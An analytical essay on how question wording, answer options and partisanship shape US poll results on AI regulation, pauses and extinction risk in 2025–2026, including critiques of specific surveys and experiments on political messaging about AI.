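| Mandatory safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
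| Government tests for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

The report treats these as eight framings of one issue and concludes that support for oversight survives changes in wording. A majority favoured oversight every time, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one favourable question. But the questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording. Someone might support mandatory tests and still want companies to write the standards.

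Three statements about controlling AI did better than any of the eight. When the poll asked whether people agreed or disagreed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. These statements included no opposing argument, unlike the questions that asked people to support or oppose a policy. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which researchers call acquiescence bias.

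The third statement was that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Although 84% of respondents agreed, the statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to address it cannot answer accurately.

Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most respondents also wanted development to slow down or stop, so they may have seen the slowdown as another benefit. A better test would mention a drawback that people dislike, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI.

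The way pollsters combine answers also affects what a poll reports. The AI Policy Institute asked who should regulate AI, and 50% would let states do so until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar states from regulating. The report combines the first two groups to say that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could combine the same 50% with the 16% to say that 66% do not want states to have lasting authority.

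### Pausing, stopping and slowing down

In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several company leaders called for a slowdown, pollsters asked Americans how fast AI should develop. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, offering two main positions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits.

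When Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Neither of Politico's two positions clearly suited people who wanted to slow down, so some of them may have chosen the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concludes from its September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

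A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. Respondents to this survey could support both options, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between stopping and slowing down.

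| What people could choose | Main alternative | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | None, since people could also support other policies | 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | June 2026 | 63% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | June 2026 | 21% |
| Pause because AI is "good enough" | Continue for the benefits | September 2026 | 48% |
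| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down | September 2026 | 30% |

The polls also differ in date, sample and detail, so the answer options can't explain every gap. But support for a halt was lowest in the two cases where people could choose a milder restriction. One would expect this if many Americans want more control over AI and consider a halt acceptable but not ideal.

Asking people about the current pace of AI development does not measure what they want done about it. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% said the pace was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial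 intelligence is developing too fast*).

Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, in May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. The seven-point difference between the polls more likely comes from the pollsters' samples and methods than from a change in opinion, since September's alarming news is unlikely to have made people more relaxed about the pace. It is therefore risky to infer a trend from two different polls.

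A Fox News poll from December 2025 offered voters two positions and found a larger majority. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). "Careful" is an attractive word, and a voter can want both care and a lead over China. Voters who thought the pace was about right also had to choose one of the two positions.

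### The effect of a middle answer

Offering a middle answer can change poll results considerably. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the gap varied widely.

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer. In that poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good. The ratio of negative to positive answers was more than five to one in Pew's survey,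 but only about three to two in Quinnipiac's.

The missing middle answer is not the only reason for this difference, because the questions also measure different things. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day can expect it to do her more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited about the spread of AI. If the missing answer were the only reason, about 25 of the 37 points in Pew's middle group would have gone to the positive side and only three to the negative side, with the rest giving no opinion. People in the middle would then be mostly mild optimists.

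The wording of the middle answer may also matter. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters almost the same question as Pew, but its middle answer was "totally neutral". Only 19% chose it, while 18% were excited and 56% concerned. Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", suits people with strong mixed feelings, who would not call themselves neutral. The two polls' samples also differ, but the share concerned was similar in both, while the share excited was twice as high in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

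Repeating the same question is the best way to measure change. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Roser points out that the 2021 question was worded differently, with a short definition of AI and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The new wording gave almost the same result in December 2022, so the change in wording probably did not cause the later rise. The wording stayed the same during that rise, which came in the eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

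Roser includes only surveys that recruited people at random, which excludes online panels that anyone can join. Such panels can attract people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The AI Policy Institute used panels of the kind Roser excludes. Its margin of error, adjusted for weighting, was 4.2 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of only 540 people. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they can't easily explain why support for a ban among the same people was 63% in one question and 21% in another.

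### What people mean by a risk of extinction

Polls from 2026 give very different answers about how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity.

| What people said | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity is "significant" or "almost certain" | September 2026 | 37% |
| The same risk is at least "moderate" | September 2026 | 63% |
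| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The first result comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The next two come from Politico's poll, in which 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The last comes from Quinnipiac's September poll. The first poll preceded the alarm of September, so a change of opinion could explain some of the gap between it and the others.

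But one person could easily give all these answers without changing her mind. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity would not call extinction likely, though she might well call the risk moderate and would almost certainly be concerned about it. Another person with the same estimate might call the risk significant. The words have no fixed numerical meaning, so two people who choose "moderate" may have very different probabilities in mind.

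Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, because someone can worry about a possibility without thinking it at all likely. Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Roser slightly overstates this result in saying that these 73% believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival, since Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were, not what they believed.

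News reports can widen the gap further. Landymore (2026) bases the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll. That majority includes people who saw a moderate risk, and they may not be terrified. Without them, the share falls to the 37% who chose one of the two stronger answers. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Results also differ when a poll asks people to compare dangers. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival may be thinking of terrorists or governments using AI, so a campaign about rogue AI could mislead by quoting that figure.

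Poll results about AI leaders can also seem to conflict. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone can believe that an executive is sincerely frightened and still not trust him to run the company safely. To learn whether executives make good messengers, pollsters should ask about the warning itself rather than general trust.

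### Reactions to the 2023 statement

In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the same poll, 86% believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. This is a much weaker claim, because a catastrophe need not cause extinction and people can think one is possible without making its prevention a global priority.

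Rethink Priorities found less agreement with the statement in its 2023 survey of American adults: 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people. Some objected to grouping AI with nuclear war and pandemics, which they thought were far more serious or immediate. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

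Only about 6% of all adults (23% of 26%) therefore both disagreed with the statement and gave disbelief in extinction as a reason. The true share of disbelievers is probably higher, because people do not write down every reason and some who agreed with the statement may also have doubted extinction. Still, it would be a mistake to count everyone who disagreed as a sceptic about extinction.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have raised agreement with the statement among some people and lowered it among others. Readers can see from it how serious the danger is supposed to be, and it places an unfamiliar risk among familiar ones. But they may also rank the three risks, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous but less urgent than nuclear war may then disagree. Rethink Priorities' analysis shows that the comparison put some people off, but it can't show whether removing it would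 raise agreement overall, because everyone read the same statement.

These answers date from 2023, before most of the public had heard much about the subject. Opinion has since changed by different amounts in different groups, which an average can hide. For example, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives.

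### Estimates of probability

Numerical answers, even from experts, also depend on the question, although numbers seem less vague than "moderate" or "concerned". In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and randomly varied the question about disaster.

In one version, respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The median was 10% in a second version, which was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. A third version limited the first question to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%.

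These medians are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Perhaps describing how the disaster might happen made it easier to imagine. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The average rose only from about 16% to about 19%.

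Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of progress. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Progress since then has made both forecasts out of date, but the gap still shows why any expert forecast should be quoted with the question that was asked.

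Members of the public are even more sensitive to the answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute compared two ways of asking them how likely human extinction is. The median estimate was a few per cent when people gave a percentage, but far less than one in a million when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events.

This change, by a factor of more than ten thousand, is far larger than any effect of a warning in the experiments on extinction messages. The percentage format may push estimates up, because someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely but possible will often write 1%, which is ten thousand times one in a million. The other format may push them down, because respondents may take its examples as a guide to a sensible answer. Neither result is clearly the public's true belief. Many people probably have no precise estimate until a pollster asks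 for one, and then base it on whatever the question provides.

For the same reason, the averages from polls that ask for percentages should not be taken literally. If the public really believed the risk of extinction was several per cent, far more people would probably treat it as an emergency.

### Agreement and salience

People can easily agree that a danger exists without considering it a priority. To measure salience, pollsters have to ask people to choose between AI and other issues. The Argument's poll asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% included AI, although 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

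That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 1.6% (27% of 6%). The published figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to make it a top issue.

The title's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because AI could have been the third most important issue for many of them. Others may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. Some probably did not mean their answer about extinction very seriously, since people may tell a pollster that a disaster is likely without changing their own plans.

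A question that uses the word "important" does not necessarily measure salience. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but the rating scale allowed people to score every goal highly. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can make that prediction without caring about AI themselves.

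Jain suggests that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. The Argument's poll ended on 3 June 2026, three months before the alarm over AI in September, so its 6% figure may already be too low.

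## Political party and the words for AI risk

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Talk of doom may have made AI a partisan issue, but liberals and conservatives may instead be dividing over AI regardless of what people call its dangers. In that case, changing the words would not bring them back together.

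### The gap between liberals and conservatives

The trend is informative only if the question stayed the same. In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned. In November, YouGov asked another 1,989 the identical question, and 43% were concerned. YouGov's summary of the trend to 2026 paraphrases the question as concern about "AI causing the end of humanity", so the 2026 wording was probably similar but may not have been identical.

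Chance is unlikely to explain why liberals went from three points below conservatives to 17 points above them, a swing of 20 points. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the standard error of that swing would be about 5.8 points. A small change in wording could explain the swing only if it affected liberals and conservatives very differently.

If the wording did stay the same, it can't explain the gap by itself, because the same words produced almost no gap in 2023. Many other changes could have contributed. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025 and sided with the AI industry, AI became much more capable, and some people may have changed whether they call themselves liberal. The words may also have picked up political associations over time. The trend alone isn't enough to separate these possible causes, because they all fall within the same three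 years.

Conservatives' concern fell by only one point, while liberals' concern rose by 19. This trend also fits poorly with the common complaint that doom talk alienates conservatives. Conservatives might have become more worried too if their leaders had not mocked "doomers", but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Some evidence suggests that support for AI development depends on which party holds power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republicans' average support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and stayed higher. The paper's hypothesis is that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party controls the government. The timing fits, but the evidence comes from a single change of government.

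Other polls show smaller or larger gaps, depending on the question. A 2025 poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. In an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in September 2026 that 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The parties may have moved apart since 2025, or they may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry.

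### Agreement on specific measures

Democrats and Republicans agree much more about what to do. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down its June poll by party.

| Measure | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 84% | 79% | 83% |
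| Compulsory safety tests before release | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 59% | 72% |
| Safety review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 60% | 56% |

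The AI Policy Institute's own figures show a 17-point gap between the parties on the temporary ban, and 24% of Republicans preferred no regulation to a ban, compared with 11% of Democrats. Yet its summary of the poll calls the differences between the parties negligible and says that the widest is 11 points, on export controls.

Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The poll included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error for the difference between them is about ten points on most questions and seven on the off switch. The five-point gap on the off switch is therefore consistent with no difference or with one of about 12 points. The parties also had little room to differ on the off switch, because almost everyone agreed with it.

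The poll provides no evidence that the word "safety" consistently reduces Republican support. Republicans were nine percentage points more likely than Democrats to support "government safety testing", but 12 points less likely to choose "safety review" over light-touch oversight. The question about testing emphasized cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned that the federal government, then under Trump, was already working with companies on such tests. Either detail could have increased Republican support. Since everyone read the word "safety", the poll can't show whether another word would have changed their answers.

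The parties divide more when a question is about the government's record. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Republicans were in power at the time, so those who gave this answer were criticising their own party's government.

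The gap between the parties was far larger when the same survey named politicians. In that survey, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was still the smallest for any of the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The questions about Harris and about regulation differ too much to compare directly, but people clearly can agree about AI rules and still prefer their own party's leader to write them.

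Older disagreements can also carry over to AI. Fox News (2026) reported that in May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Americans disagree about international cooperation on many subjects, so this split probably has little to do with the words used for AI risk.

### Experiments on ideology and political messages

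Two large experiments tested how people across the political spectrum respond to AI policies and messages. The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the first, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal had a randomly chosen aim (safety or innovation), authority (government or companies) and level (national or international).

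People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. Left–right ideology did not shape these preferences or predict whether people thought AI needed regulation.

This is good evidence against a general rule that the left wants safe AI and the right wants fast progress. However, the analysis of ideology combined seven countries with very different politics, so averaging could hide a gap between Democrats and Republicans among the 2,012 Americans. The proposals also had no party sponsors, unlike most real bills.

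In the other experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician takes a position on AI. In October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, predicted job losses and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and mentioned both possibilities in the balanced one.

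The table shows the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading none.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups.

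Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both mobilisation and polarisation. The conclusion about mobilisation holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, made people more likely to want intervention without detectably reducing signatures. The conclusion about polarisation depends on an unusual measure. The researchers offered people optimistic, pessimistic and balanced petitions, and counted a shift towards the balanced one as less polarisation. Such a shift could happen even while supporters of rival parties moved further apart.

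A survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues found more division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects matched their existing political preferences. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt. These findings are compatible with Battiston and colleagues' experiment, because a message can shift the left and the right by the same amount even if they start with different views.

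### Party cues and the meaning of words

Neither experiment varied the politician's party, so neither tested party cues, which work differently from the meaning of a word. Someone who takes "AI security" to mean protection from hackers has an idea of what the policy does, but someone who hears only that Republicans support an AI bill may form an opinion while learning almost nothing about its content.

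A word can become a cue to the speaker's politics once people know who uses it. "Death tax" and "estate tax" name the same American tax, but a voter who hears a politician say "death tax" can guess that the politician is a Republican. If "AI safety" has become such a cue, a new name might help only until people notice that the same campaigners are using it.

Research on other subjects suggests that AI policy is vulnerable to party cues. In a study described by LSE (2019), cues influenced opinions about preschool policy more than opinions about unemployment benefits, where people could more easily tell the liberal position from the conservative one. Few voters can tell whether licensing advanced AI models is a liberal or a conservative idea, so AI is probably more like preschool policy. The study also found that explaining an unfamiliar policy's consequences could counteract partisan bias.

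People also follow their party less when they suspect its motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which a party's endorsement had significantly less influence on its supporters when they learned that it had adopted the position because of lobbying by interest groups and donors. The experiments were not about AI, but the finding could matter there, since each side accuses the other of serving wealthy backers.

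*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to a party-cue experiment on AI policy. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about such uses by Republicans. The survey also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should be paused immediately. Among 1,477 participants who generally viewed Republicans much more favourably than Democrats, about 41% said yes. But the experiment linked each party to misconduct rather than to a position on AI. A Republican who read about Democrats' deception might support a pause because of the deception, regardless of which party supported the pause.

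Some polls name politicians without varying the names. The AI Policy Institute told all respondents that the whistleblower bill came from Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat. Having a sponsor from each party may have contributed to the nearly equal support of 68% and 70%, but the bill's content may have too.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from five public figures. Among American voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement received the least support. The quotations made different claims, so the results can't show whether the speaker affected agreement. Attributing the Pope's words to Andreessen for half the sample would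 have tested this better.

An experiment could test whether people react to a word's meaning or to the party they associate with it. Researchers would describe the same bill as an "AI safety" bill to some people and an "AI security" bill to others, and randomly attribute it to a Democrat, a Republican or no named sponsor. If Republicans dislike "safety" because it sounds Democratic, the dislike should mostly disappear when they learn that a Republican sponsored the bill. If they dislike it because they think it means censorship, the sponsor's party should make less difference.

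Even without any sponsors, this experiment would need about 12,500 Democrats and Republicans to reliably detect a five-point difference between the parties' reactions to the two names. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registered an experiment that asks 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before they answer questions about AI policy. A sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between the two identity groups' reactions.

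### "Doomer" as a political label

In 2023, "doomer" was mainly used in a dispute within the technology industry. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman that November, Fortune (2023) described a conflict between "accelerationists" and "doomers" dating back to the company's founding. Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for "effective accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible.

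David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought the label "doomer" into the White House. He entered the debate in August 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. In November, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network funded by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. By January 2026, he was warning that pessimism could make the United States lose its race with China, according to Fortune (2026).

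Sacks's evidence for the "Doomer Industrial Complex" was weak. The journalist Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small group of donors. That sum included money for studying the risk, so it was not all spent on publicity. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks.

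Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This gap can't show that the donors changed American opinion, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that the billionaires discuss. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people's fears would probably be closer to the donors' own.

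Others in the industry have since used the label. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections, have accused "doomers" of holding back progress. The super PACs' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

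These episodes can't show how the word "doomer" by itself affects opinion, and no experiment has tested it. "Doomer Industrial Complex" combines an insulting name with an accusation about money, and the person who popularised it worked for a Republican president. If Republicans became less worried about AI after hearing the phrase, the cause could be the insult, the accusation or the association with a Republican president.

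### Whether "AI safety" has become partisan

Several writers say that "AI safety" is now a partisan phrase too. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* says the term has become more contentious since 2025. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a Substack post, argues that the Trump administration and technology companies have conflated the term with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction, though the author is unsure how well this has worked. One such attack, The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, accuses the movement of building the infrastructure for automated censorship.

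These sources show that some politicians and writers treat the phrase as a political target, but not how voters react to it. No published experiment seems to support the claim that the phrase itself divides voters.

The claim is more plausible for politicians. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. NOTUS calls the method subjective, and moved a dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their offices objected. The sorting also measures attitudes to AI, which could divide Congress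 even if nobody used the word "safety".

The dispute may be partly about what "safety" covers. Someone who thinks it means preventing chatbots from expressing conservative opinions could oppose it and still want an off switch for AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists competing definitions of the problem as one of four possible triggers of partisan conflict over AI policy. If differing definitions are the cause, advocates would do better to say exactly which danger they mean than to look for a name that Republicans like. That explanation would also fit the dial tests, in which conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

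Some advocates have switched from "AI safety" to "AI security". Leicht expects lawmakers to see through the change because they have heard the same arguments for years from "AI safety" advocates. He thinks advocates will need a better explanation of the difference than that Republicans like the word "security". His prediction is reasonable for lawmakers who know the people involved, but voters who don't know them may take the new name at face value.

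Many conservatives share the concerns associated with AI safety, whatever name they use for them. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing movement of AI sceptics among Trump's supporters. Some worry about jobs or children, some object on religious grounds, and others fear long-term, existential threats.

### The 2026 midterm campaigns

The campaigns before the November 2026 congressional elections show how politicians and activists used these words, but not how the words affected voters. Candidates choose language to suit their districts, and voters also consider the economy, the president and everything else a candidate says. Even if candidates who attacked "doomers" lost more often, the label might not have caused their losses.

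Trump's decisions probably did more than any label to shape the parties' positions on AI. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that his action against state regulation "clarified the ideological alignments" around AI and made candidates in both parties consider where they stood. This is an interpretation of events, but it explains how the parties could have divided without a change in vocabulary.

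Many Republican voters disagreed with the president's position. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute itself advocates these policies, and poll answers about a hypothetical candidate may not predict how people vote when the alternative is a Democrat.

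Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left all supported a declaration whose priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The declaration might have appealed to both sides because of its plain wording, its content or the familiar allies among its signatories.

Conservative language did not protect the activist group Humans First from attacks by other conservatives. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the group calls for an "America First AI policy" and protests against data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime figure in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and its spokesperson campaigned for Trump in 2016. Conservative outlets still disavowed the group, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. The accusation was about who was behind the group, so different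 words would not have answered it.

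## Evidence from experts, legislators and governments

Most people who rate the phrase "existential risk" in a survey are new to it, and their answer has no consequences for them. An AI researcher, by contrast, may have rejected the case for AI risk years ago, and will notice a weak step in an argument that most readers would miss. A politician who endorses a warning has to defend it to colleagues, journalists and voters. When a minister renames a government body, its staff may take the new name as an instruction about what to work on.

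Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may depend heavily on whoever briefs them. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans. The questions were worded the same way both times, so wording can't explain the rise. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys is a more likely cause, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others.

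Specialists also need terms for coordinating with one another, which matters little to the public. *AI Security Priorities*, written by industry leaders, officials and researchers, calls for the field to agree on its terminology but does not include this among its ten most important priorities. A precise term that suits specialists might still be a poor choice for communicating with the public.

### Four passages for AI experts

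To test whether warnings change the minds of people who work on AI, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part each read one of four passages, assigned at random. Two were the passages by Stuart Russell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning by the technologist Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention existential risk.

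The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but neither this change nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. The paper shows the results for each passage only in charts.

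Field concludes that experts generally received "expert-backed perspectives" better than alarmist scenarios or media pieces. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one passage by Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook that many participants probably knew. His name may have impressed them as much as his argument. In AI Impacts' poll of the public, by contrast, an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument.

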